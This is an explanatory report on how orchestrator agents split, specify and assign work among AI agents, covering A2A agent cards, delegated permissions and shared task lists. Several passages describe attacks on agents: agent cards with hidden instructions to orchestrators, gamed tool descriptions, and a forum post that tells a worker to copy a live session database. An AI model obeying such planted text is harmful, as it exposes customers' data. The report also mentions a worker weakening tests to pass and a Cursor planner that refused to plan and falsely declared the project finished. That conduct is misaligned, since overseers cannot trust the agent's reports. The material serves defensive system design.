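Agent-Oriented Planning checks whether some agent can do each subtask. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, also takes into account what happens if the agent fails and whether anyone can check its work. It lists 11 properties of a task that a person or agent should weigh when delegating it. The table applies them to the script that converts stored sessions in the live database.

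| Property | What it measures | The conversion script |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Difficulty and number of steps | Moderate |
| Criticality | How serious a failure would be | High, since customers could be locked out |
| Uncertainty | How unclear the situation or the chance of success is | High if old sessions come in unknown formats |
| Duration | How long the work takes | Short |
| Cost | Tokens, fees and energy | Low |
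| Resource requirements | Tools, data access and skills | Access to the live database |
| Constraints | Operational, ethical and legal limits | Privacy law, and a fixed time to run |
| Verifiability | How easily someone can check the result | Good on a copy, poor on the live system |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the effects | Poor without a backup |
| Contextuality | How much background and sensitive information the worker needs | High, since sessions belong to real customers |
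| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of taste | Low |

These properties help the delegator decide which subtasks can run in parallel, who should do them and how closely to supervise them. Some subtasks should go to people, which complicates the plan because people are slower and cost more. The delegator can skip this process for a short, routine and low-risk task.

The framework's main rule for splitting is "contract-first decomposition", which lets the delegator hand over a subtask only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the delegator keeps dividing the subtask until each part can be verified with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

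The delegator drafts several ways to split the job, matches each to the available agents, and estimates its cost, duration and chance of success. It keeps the rejected drafts in case circumstances change. The final specification sets out the worker's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report and what certificates it needs to prove its ability.

After the split, the framework has agents bid for subtasks and sign contracts that protect the worker as well as the delegator, for instance with compensation if the delegator cancels. The delegator monitors progress, and completed work adds to an agent's reputation. If a reversible subtask fails, the system can reassign it automatically, but if an irreversible and critical one fails, the system must stop the work or bring in a person. A worker that passes part of its subtask to another agent remains responsible for the result.

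This proposal is untested, and its rule of dividing until everything is verifiable has at least two problems. First, some qualities don't divide into testable parts. An orchestrator can test whether the admin panel loads and whether each button works, but somebody still has to judge whether the panel is easy to use. Second, the rule can require splitting steps that depend closely on each other, which Yuan and colleagues found does harm.

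### How errors multiply

Splitting a job more finely also means that more parts have to succeed. If a job has eight subtasks, each with a 95% chance of success, and all must succeed independently, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

If a job needs every subtask to succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, a job with 20 subtasks succeeds about 36% of the time. For a job with eight subtasks to succeed 95% of the time, each subtask would need a success rate of about 99.4%.

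The same multiplication applies to a single agent working through eight steps, but that agent can return to an earlier step when a later one reveals a mistake. A worker that receives a faulty result from another worker may not know enough to recognise the error.

Checking helps a great deal. Suppose a check catches 90% of failures, never rejects good work, and leads to one new attempt that again has a 95% chance of success. Each subtask then succeeds with probability

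0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993,

and the whole job succeeds about 94% of the time. This is the best argument for making every subtask verifiable.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely when all the workers are copies of one model and follow instructions from the same orchestrator. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the orchestrator misreads the notes on the new library and every worker fails as a result. If each subtask still has a 95% chance of success overall, the chance that all eight succeed rises to about 88%. If the subtasks always succeed or fail together, it is 95%.

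Correlated errors therefore make complete success more likely, but they also make the failures worse. The orchestrator usually has to repair only one or two subtasks when errors are independent, but may have to redo all eight when an error is shared. The 94% above is too high because a new attempt from the same instructions will probably fail in the same way, and a checker that shares the misunderstanding will approve the result.

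Shared errors also make backups less useful. If a job needs only one of three independent attempts to succeed, and each has a 60% chance, at least one will succeed 94% of the time. If all three fail for the same reasons, the chance stays at 60%. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a small number of models could cause failures to spread through a whole network of agents, though they don't measure the effect.

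### Writing a subtask specification

Many shared errors come from the instructions, so the instructions are worth writing carefully. The table shows two ways to hand over the billing program, using invented figures and file names.

| Part | Vague version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Update billing for the new library. | Make the nightly billing program check sessions with version 4 of the login library. Invoices must not change. |
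| Inputs | It's all in the codebase. | The folder `services/billing`, the notes on version 4, the finished shared configuration file, and 200 test accounts with their current invoices. |
| Limits | Don't break anything. | Change files only in `services/billing`. Stop after two hours or 500,000 tokens. |
| Permitted tools | Use whatever you need. | Read the whole codebase. Edit and run tests in a separate copy. Do not use the live database, the payment system or email. |
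| Acceptance test | Make sure it works. | All existing billing tests pass without changes to the tests, and the 200 invoices are identical to the current ones. Include the full test output. |
| When to hand back | Tell me if there's a problem. | Stop and report if version 4 lacks a feature that billing uses, if a test seems wrong, or if the work requires a change outside the folder. Return the unfinished work. |

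A capable worker might do well with the vague version, but the orchestrator would have trouble telling whether it had, because "Make sure it works" leaves the worker to choose its own test. The useful version also forbids changes to the existing tests, because a worker could otherwise make a failing test pass by weakening it.

A worker needs to know when to hand work back, because otherwise it has to choose between guessing and giving up. If the new library lacks a feature, the worker might write a substitute that passes the tests but conflicts with another service. The orchestrator can see all four services, so it is better placed to decide.

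The line about tools is only an instruction, so the system also has to limit the worker's authority by withholding access to the live database.

### What a worker cannot see

Even a careful specification leaves out most of the job, so a worker may lack a fact it needs. Li and colleagues give their detector an example about a plane that carries 300 passengers, flies full from Brazil to Nigeria and returns 75% full. The subtasks are to find the number of passengers on each flight and then the total, but none of them includes the figure of 300, so the workers would have to guess it or ask for it.

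It helps to let workers look up what they need. When Yuan and colleagues turned off SAIGE's retrieval of earlier results, its score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.2. *D3MAS* proposes showing every agent the full hierarchy of subtasks, so each knows what the others are doing.

Missing context also makes it harder for a worker to judge whether its work is safe. Suppose the orchestrator asks a worker for a script that deletes old sessions. The script is harmless on a test database but could log out thousands of customers on the live one. A worker that knows where the script will run can ask for a backup first, or refuse to continue without one. It might therefore be sensible to state in every specification what the result is for and what it will affect.

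Tomašev and colleagues point out that a malicious delegator can also hide context deliberately, by dividing a harmful job into parts that look innocent, so that its purpose may be visible only when the results are combined. For example, one agent might list a company's accounting staff, another write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, and a third copy the design of the company's login page. Each request has ordinary uses, but together they prepare a fraud. The risk grows when agents pass work on to other agents, since each may accept any instruction that doesn't break an obvious rule.

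Giving every worker the full context would make such a plan easier to notice, but it would use more tokens and expose private information to more agents. The orchestrator could instead check the whole request before splitting it and the combined result before releasing it, which would use fewer tokens. These checks don't work if the orchestrator is itself malicious, or if a person divides the job by hand and gives the parts to unrelated agents, so that no agent sees the whole request.

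## Describing what each agent can do and is allowed to do

Once a specification is written, an orchestrator has to find an agent that can carry it out. This is easy if all the workers are copies of one model that the same developer set up. An agent from another company is harder to judge because the orchestrator can't see its model, tools or instructions. The orchestrator usually has to start from the agent's description of itself.

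### What an agent card contains

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for agents with different owners to find each other and exchange work. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The current version, 1.0, dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, meaning that the caller sees the agent's card and the progress of its task, but not how the agent works.

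An agent card is a file in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The publisher normally puts it on its own website at the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so a program can find it using only the site's domain. A caller can also get cards from a registry or a list prepared by a developer.

The card has 14 fields, eight of which are mandatory. The table shows how a security company might fill in most of them for an invented agent that reviews login systems.

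| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` (mandatory) | What the agent is for | LoginCheck, "Reviews login code for security faults" |
| `version` (mandatory) | The publisher's version number for the agent | 2.3.0 |
| `supportedInterfaces` (mandatory) | Where and how to contact the agent, in order of preference | Two addresses, each with a communication method and a protocol version |
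| `capabilities` (mandatory) | Optional features of the protocol | Can stream its progress, cannot send notifications |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` (mandatory) | Types of data the agent accepts and returns | Plain text |
| `skills` (mandatory) | What the agent can do | "Session review" |
| `provider` | The organisation behind the agent | The security company |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | How callers must identify themselves | An access token |
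| `signatures` | Evidence of who signed the card | One digital signature |

The remaining two fields link to documentation and an icon. The name `capabilities` is misleading, since that field only covers features such as streaming. The agent's abilities belong under `skills`.

Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description, tags and, optionally, sample requests. LoginCheck's "Session review" might have the description "Finds ways to steal or reuse a login session" and the sample request "Check whether a session still works after the user logs out." Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". Publishers can write almost anything in a skill. There is no shared vocabulary, so two agents may use "session review" for different services. There is also no standard field for a success rate or for the model the agent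 runs on.

### Choosing a worker from its card

Suppose the orchestrator in the login job wants an outside agent to review the four services before the merge. It would go through these steps:

1. It gets the addresses of some candidates from the developer or a registry.
2. It downloads each card and checks that the mandatory fields are present.
3. It puts the names, descriptions and skills into its own context, next to the specification of the subtask.
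4. Its language model compares them and picks an agent.
5. An ordinary program goes down the chosen agent's list of interfaces, takes the first one it supports and sends the task.

The protocol standardises the card and the exchange of tasks, but leaves the choice in step 4 to the developer. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent still requires either a model call or a routing table that the developer writes. If a model chooses, its decision depends heavily on text written by the candidate agents' owners, who may profit if their agent is chosen.

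### What a signature on a card proves

A caller downloads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation of the open-source agent framework AG2, lists what someone could do by tampering with a card: send the caller's requests to a different address, remove a security requirement or add abilities the agent doesn't have.

A digital signature can reveal changes to the card. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, and then computes a signature from that text and a private key. The caller puts its copy into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one word since the card was signed, the check fails.

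A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this card. It identifies the publisher only if the caller has good reason to connect the key with that publisher. An attacker can sign a false card with a new key, so the caller should accept only keys from sources it already trusts. The caller then has to decide separately whether it wants to work with the publisher.

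The signature is not evidence that the agent can do what the card claims. If the security company exaggerates LoginCheck's skill and signs the card, the signature proves only that the exaggeration came from the company. Signing cards and checking signatures are also both optional, so a caller may well receive an unsigned card.

### Agent cards on the public internet

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. That is a small number for the A2A protocol, which more than 150 organisations supported by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Many companies may use the protocol only between their own agents, whose cards outsiders can't download.

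Two people read all 310 cards independently and agreed on the label for 300 of them. After discussing the rest, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent named Einstein. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included an instruction that for certain requests "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The readers judged only the text of the cards, so a benign label doesn't mean the agent was good at its job.

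The researchers describe ten ways to manipulate a card:

- **To influence the choice**, a publisher can include hidden instructions to the orchestrator, unsupported boasts or messages to an automated checker.
- **To misrepresent the agent**, it can list false skills, skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose, or skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together.
- **To avoid detection**, it can use look-alike characters, bury an instruction in irrelevant text, disguise an address, or leave fields missing or contradictory.

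SECCARD checks an agent's card before the orchestrator uses it. A program first confirms that the mandatory fields are present. A set of fixed rules then gives the card points for suspicious features, such as invisible characters or claims that the agent is the best. Finally, a separate language model reads the main text and classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, which limits the damage if a card manipulates it.

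The researchers tried nine models as the judge in three tests. The first used the 310 real cards. For the second, they made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign real cards, one for every kind of manipulation. The third used 260 manipulated cards that a language model invented. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Judge | Untrustworthy real cards detected | Benign real cards wrongly flagged | Altered cards detected | Invented cards detected |
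|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 did best overall, but its false alarms would still be a nuisance. It flagged 39 of the 310 real cards, and 14 of those were benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 untrustworthy cards but also 129 benign ones, so an orchestrator that relied on it would reject nearly half of the honest agents.

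In the paper's headline result, GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the altered cards with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That rate comes from one mistake on 60 unaltered cards, so the 5.0% rate across all 282 benign cards is a better guide. A real attacker could also rewrite a card until it passed, which the researchers leave to future work. The judge read at most 6 kilobytes of each card, enough to cover over 95% of the real ones. An orchestrator that reads a longer card in full may encounter an instruction that was outside the judge's input.

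Guirao Aguilera and colleagues recommend treating every card as untrusted input and checking it before it can affect the choice of agent. A developer could accept benign cards and hold the others for review, with stricter rules where a bad choice would do more harm. They also suggest monitoring agents after they start work, since an agent with an honest-looking card may still behave badly.

### How wording changes the choice

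These tests measured whether a model could spot a manipulated card, but not whether an orchestrator would have chosen the agent it described. Most of the evidence on that question comes from experiments with tools, which models also select by reading short descriptions.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) tested edits to the descriptions of competing tools. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with a suitably edited description over 10 times as much as one with its original description. The models had little besides the descriptions to go on, but anyone can write a confident description, including the owner of a worse tool.

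The result probably applies to agent cards too, since the orchestrator's model makes the same kind of choice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten manipulations would work unchanged on tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to an attacker's address.

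GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for newer ones. Newer models aren't always better at recognising a boast, even when asked to look for one. GPT-5.5 detected 86% of the invented cards with exaggerated or unsupported claims, but Claude Opus 4.8 detected only 57%, fewer than the older Llama 3.1 (66%). A model that can recognise a boast might still be swayed by it when choosing an agent.

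An orchestrator could reduce the effect by converting every description into the same plain list of tasks, inputs and outputs before comparing them. This would remove "industry-leading" from LoginCheck's card, but not a false claim that LoginCheck can review mobile apps.

### Four grounds for believing a capability claim

To check a claim, an orchestrator needs evidence that the agent's owner can't simply write. It can look at the agent's past work, give it some sample tasks or ask for a certificate from an independent examiner. All three take more effort than reading a card, and they can mislead in different ways.

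| Ground | Cost | How it can mislead | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Almost nothing | The owner exaggerates, or describes what the agent is meant to do | The text stays the same until someone edits it |
| Track record | Low, but a new agent has none | The earlier tasks were easier, or the owner invented some of the results | Old results describe the old model |
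| Test on sample tasks | The price of running and checking the samples | The samples are too few, too easy or already familiar to the model | The result is out of date at once, but a new test can be quick |
| Third-party certificate | High for the owner, low for the orchestrator | The examiner tested something narrower, or depends on the owner's fees | The result is out of date at once, and renewal may be slow |

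A track record can mislead even if every entry in it is true. Suppose one worker has completed 95 of 100 jobs and another only 70 of 100. The first completed all 90 of its simple edits but only 5 of its 10 database jobs. The second completed all 10 of its simple edits and 60 of its 90 database jobs. On this evidence, the second worker is the better choice for a database job, with a success rate of 67% against 50%. The orchestrator would miss this if it kept only the totals.

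Sample tasks allow a fairer comparison because every candidate can do the same ones. But a small test can't establish that an agent is very reliable. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time, failing about one task in seven, still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent tasks in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the orchestrator would need about 300 successes in a row. That many trials are practical for short tasks that a program can check, but not for a full security review.

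The kind of certificate Tomašev and colleagues propose makes sense when testing an agent is too expensive or dangerous for each customer to do separately. The signature on a certificate, like the one on a card, proves who issued it, so the certificate's value depends on how carefully the issuer tested the agent and which version it tested.

All four grounds become less reliable when an owner replaces the model behind an agent. The owner can do this without changing the card, so the card's signature remains valid. The new model will often be better on average, but it may be worse at the task the orchestrator needs. A cautious orchestrator would store the agent's version number with each result and repeat a short test whenever the number changes. It would also repeat the test occasionally in case the owner forgets to update the number.

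For most subtasks, it seems sensible to use the cards only to draw up a shortlist, then test the candidates on a few samples. The orchestrator can also ask each candidate to estimate its chance of success on the subtask, but that estimate is another self-description until the orchestrator has results to compare it with.

### Forms of delegated authority

None of this evidence gives an agent permission to do anything. The security fields on LoginCheck's card specify how callers identify themselves to LoginCheck. They don't give LoginCheck access to the callers' files. Someone who controls those files has to grant that access.

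*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats such a grant as a contract whose conditions a system checks whenever the agent tries to use it. The paper contrasts this with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user. An OAuth application receives a token with a list of permissions that doesn't adapt if circumstances change. The table applies the paper's six forms of delegation to the login job.

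| Form of delegation | What it allows | Example from the login job |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The worker has all the developer's permissions |
| Scoped | Only certain actions or resources | The worker may edit `services/billing` and nothing else |
| Conditional | Action only while a condition holds | The worker may run the conversion script only if a fresh backup exists |
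| Time-limited | Action only within a set period | The permission lasts from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. |
| Depth-limited | Only a set number of further handovers | With a limit of 0, the worker can't pass the permission on, and with a limit of 1, it can pass it on once |
| Group | Action only after several people approve | Two engineers must approve the script |

A developer can combine these restrictions in one grant. For example, the conversion script might need a grant that covers one database, requires a backup, lasts an hour and allows no further handovers.

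In Ibrahim and Li's model, an agent may view a folder only if it meets two requirements. It must have an active session in the scope that the folder belongs to, such as the engineering department. It must also have received authority from someone who may view the folder, either directly or through other agents. The people and agents who can view a folder are therefore

people with access ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with delegated authority),

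where ∪ means that membership of either group is enough, and ∩ means that an agent must belong to both.

In their example, Bob may view a folder of design documents in the engineering scope. He delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent can view the folder once it starts a session in that scope. It loses access when the hour ends or when someone removes its session from the scope, even if Bob can still view the folder.

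The protection depends on how narrow the scope is. If the engineering scope contains 50 folders that Bob may view, the agent can view all 50, even if its subtask needs only one. The developer could prevent this by creating a separate scope for the subtask.

Authority should also narrow each time one agent passes it to another. Ibrahim and Li leave it to each organisation to define what counts as narrower, because there is no general answer. For example, permission to edit one service is neither narrower nor broader than permission to read all four.

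### Giving a subagent only what it needs

A worker that inherits the orchestrator's permissions, as in many coding tools, can do as much damage as the orchestrator could. It might cause that damage by mistake or because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

Suppose the worker on the admin panel looks up the new login library on a public forum, and one post contains a hidden instruction to copy the live session database to an outside address. A worker that can reach only the admin panel's folder and the forum can't obey it. If the worker has inherited the orchestrator's access to the database, only its own judgment could stop it. When four workers inherit all of the orchestrator's access, an attacker can reach the live database through any of five agents, compared with one if only the worker that runs the conversion script has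 access.

The hidden text may also override a written instruction to leave the database alone, so Ibrahim and Li argue that the system around the agent should enforce its limits.

Narrow permissions interrupt the work more often, since nobody can predict everything a worker will need. In A2A, an agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task, mark it as `AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. The caller can agree, refuse or negotiate. If the caller is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to that agent.

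According to Ghumare, an agent gains no permissions from the pause itself, and a credential it receives during one pause doesn't automatically cover later requests on the same task. The credential should also go directly to the agent that needs it, because if it is passed back down a chain of agents, each of them can read it.

### When ability and permission don't match

The worker on the billing program may be **able but not permitted** to convert the live sessions. Suppose it wrote the script and ran it on a copy of the database, and all 10,000 test sessions still worked afterwards. This is good evidence that it can do the subtask, but its grant covers only the copy, so it should stop and hand the script back. The orchestrator can then ask the developer for a one-hour grant on the live database, or the developer can run the script. The successful test is a good reason to approve the request,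 but the worker has to wait for approval.

The worker on the mobile server may be **permitted but not able** to fix a fault that logs users out when their phone switches from wi-fi to a mobile network. It has permission to edit every file involved, but the fault appears only on a real phone, and the worker has no tool that controls one. It can change the code and run the server's tests, but those tests also passed before the change, so the worker can't use them to check whether the fault is gone. The permission system will allow each edit whether or not it fixes the fault. Giving this worker more permissions wouldn't help, so the orchestrator needs an agent or a person with access to a phone.

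## Assigning from the centre or letting agents choose from a shared list

Once the orchestrator knows roughly what each worker is able and allowed to do, it can match workers to subtasks itself, or it can put the subtasks on a shared list and let workers take them, with or without bidding.

### Planning ahead or dispatching step by step

A central planner assigns all or much of the work before it starts. A step-by-step orchestrator assigns each worker only its next task, then checks the results before assigning more. In the login job, a planner might give one worker the web shop followed by the admin panel. A step-by-step orchestrator would first hand out the other three services, then give the admin panel to whichever worker finished first. Planning ahead needs fewer model calls, but it delays the admin panel if the web shop takes twice as long as expected.

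If the planner knows how long each worker would take, an ordinary program can find the best allocation. Suppose the estimates for two workers are these:

| | Web shop | Billing |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Worker B | 2 hours | 6 hours |

If worker A takes the web shop because it is A's quickest task, B has to do billing and the total is 7 hours of work. Giving billing to A and the web shop to B cuts the total to 4 hours.

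The Hungarian algorithm finds this answer by first subtracting the smallest figure in each row from every figure in that row, which leaves 0 and 1 for A, and 0 and 4 for B. It then does the same for each column, which leaves 0 and 0 for A, and 0 and 3 for B. Subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column doesn't change which allocation has the lowest total, so an allocation that uses only zeros is the best one. Here that means billing for A and the web shop for B. Larger tables can need further steps.

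*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could solve such tables without the algorithm. Larger models generally did better but cost more. Invalid answers included giving one agent two tasks, leaving a task with no agent and inventing a lower cost. An orchestrator with reliable estimates should run the algorithm instead, but orchestrators rarely have them.

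### Filling orders in a simulated kitchen

The same researchers compared ways of directing agents in CuisineWorld, a game in which agents fetch ingredients, cook them and deliver dishes before the orders expire. New orders keep arriving, so no plan can cover the whole game. They tried three methods with one to six agents:

- **Orchestrator:** one large model chooses every action for every agent.
- **Planner:** a large model writes a general plan and revises it only when a dish enters or leaves the list of orders. Smaller models read the plan and choose their own actions.
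- **Individual:** each smaller model decides alone.

The table shows the results for six agents, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the large model and Llama 3.1 70B as the smaller one.

| Method | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Planner | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |
| Individual | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |

The orchestrator completed the most orders, 21 more than the planner, but the planner completed more orders per dollar. Each of those extra orders cost about 53 cents, so the orchestrator is better than the planner only if an order is worth more than that.

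Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that planning is more efficient, and found that agents with a planner were idle less often. But the orchestrator used an expensive model for every action, while the planner left most actions to a cheap one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A planner with equally strong workers might have completed more orders than the orchestrator, or lost its advantage in cost. The orchestrator's lead in completed orders also depended on using Claude as the large model. With GPT-4o instead, the planner with Llama workers completed more orders at four of the six team sizes.

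In a further test, the planner directed mixed teams whose workers ran on different models. Without information about the workers, it struggled to tell good ones from bad ones during the game. When the researchers gave it each model's rate of successful actions, the teams completed more orders per dollar, especially if they included weak workers. These rates came from the same game, so the result supports keeping records of workers' results, but it provides little evidence about whether self-descriptions such as agent cards would help.

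The two better models also outperformed a team of three that included the weakest, so an assigner that knows a worker is weak should sometimes give it no work.

### The shared list as an algorithm

A shared list leaves the final choice to the workers. Each entry has a subtask's specification, its state (open, claimed or finished), the subtasks it depends on, the name of the worker that has claimed it and the time when the claim expires. The list works like this:

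1. A free worker looks for an open subtask whose dependencies are all finished.
2. It asks to claim the subtask. The program that manages the list changes the state to "claimed" only if it is still "open".
3. If another worker has already claimed the subtask, the worker returns to step 1.
4. The worker does the subtask and renews its claim at regular intervals.
5. When the result is ready, the program marks the subtask finished. Any subtask that was waiting only for this one can now be claimed.
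6. If a worker stops renewing its claim, the claim expires and the subtask becomes open again.

Claude Code's agent teams use a similar list, in which each task is pending, in progress or completed. According to Anthropic, a file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task, and completing a task automatically unlocks those that depend on it.

However, teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. In the login job, forgetting to mark the shared configuration file as done could hold up all four services. The user then has to correct the entry or tell the lead to remind the teammate. It would be better for a program to mark the subtask finished as soon as its tests pass than to let the claim expire, since an expired claim would reopen finished work for another agent to repeat.

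Expiry is useful when a worker crashes. If claims last 30 minutes and workers renew them every 10, a crash blocks a subtask for at most 30 minutes, even if the subtask takes four hours. But if a worker only stalls and resumes after 40 minutes, another worker may already have claimed the subtask. The program can handle this by numbering the claims on each subtask and accepting a result only from the worker with the latest claim.

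### How two workers take the same subtask

Step 2 works only if the claim is atomic, which means that checking the state and changing it happen as a single operation that nothing can interrupt. If the worker checks first and writes afterwards, another worker can act in between:

| Moment | Worker A | Worker B | Entry for billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the entry | | Open |
| 2 | | Reads the entry | Open |
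| 3 | Writes its name | | Claimed by A |
| 4 | | Writes its name | Claimed by B |
| 5 | Starts work | Starts work | Claimed by B |

Both workers followed the rules as they understood them, and both are now changing the billing program. Such collisions are much more likely with language models than with ordinary programs, because a model can take many seconds after reading the shared list to decide what to write, while an ordinary program might write within a few thousandths of a second.

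With an atomic claim, B's request at moment 4 fails because the entry is no longer open. Many common tools can provide atomic claims. For example, the command that creates a folder fails if the folder already exists, so if several workers try to create a folder called `billing`, only one succeeds. Course slides from UT Austin use this method for parallel coding agents.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

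In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a large project that ran without an orchestrator. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents ran for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

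An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder in git, a system that tracks changes to code. Git rejects an update from an agent whose copy is out of date, so if two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to fetch the other's claim and pick something else. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and removed its claim file. The method depends on agents using the same name for the same task, since git would not detect a conflict between `parse_if_statement.txt` and `if_parser.txt`.

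Carlini found that agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

He solved this by dividing the work differently. A new test used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the test could narrow the fault down to a few files. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again, still without an orchestrator.

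Carlini gave some agents fixed jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, so the project wasn't entirely self-organised. It also had unusually good tests, and he considers nearly perfect tests essential for this kind of work.

Much larger teams can share information in a similar way. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can check every step of a formal proof, so this job also gave the agents reliable feedback.

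### Why self-coordination failed at Cursor

In January 2026, Willison drew attention to experiments at the coding-tool company Cursor, where agents had tried to coordinate themselves with much less success. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a group of equal agents that used one shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

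The agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

The lock was a bad fit for language models because it covered the whole file and relied on each agent to release it. In Carlini's system, a claim covered one task, so an agent that forgot to remove its claim blocked only that task. An even safer design has an ordinary program hold the lock only while it changes an entry, so the model never has to manage the lock.

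Cursor then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely, but rejected a change if the file had been updated since the agent last read it. This made the system more reliable. However, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress. Better locks can't solve this problem. If agents may choose any open subtask, someone has to make sure the hard ones get done.

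Cursor's next designs were more centralised, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains what went wrong with them. In one, a planner wrote a complete plan and a lead agent handed out the tasks. The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan couldn't adapt to problems the workers discovered. In another, a single agent planned and dispatched tasks continuously, but it had too many responsibilities. It began doing the work itself, refused to plan more than a few tasks and announced too early that the project was finished.

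The final design combines central planning with self-assignment. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts again. The planners write tasks but do no coding, and they don't know which worker will take each task. A worker takes a task, completes it on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the work.

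While building a web browser, this system reached about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour. That figure measures activity rather than quality, and Cursor never intended anyone to use the browser. Lin also improved the instructions during the project, so the designs were not tested under the same conditions. His descriptions of the failures are probably more reliable than any estimate of how much the final design helped.

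### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

The August 2026 study in which Anthropic tested the search for vulnerabilities also compared ways of organising agents whose work did depend on each other's. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts:

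- The agents should form teams and work together.
- They should form particular teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- One agent was the chief executive, and the others should take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. All three produced games that didn't run at human speed and had interfaces nobody could understand. Since every version failed, the experiment can't show which structure would work best for a job the models can do.

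The choice of model made a much bigger difference to how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged. It also measured code sharing, which is how much of an agent's files other agents wrote, with each file weighted by the fraction the agent wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

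| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and far fewer as the group grew | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, as agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Agents can merge all their separate parts and still have a game that doesn't work, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of good coordination.

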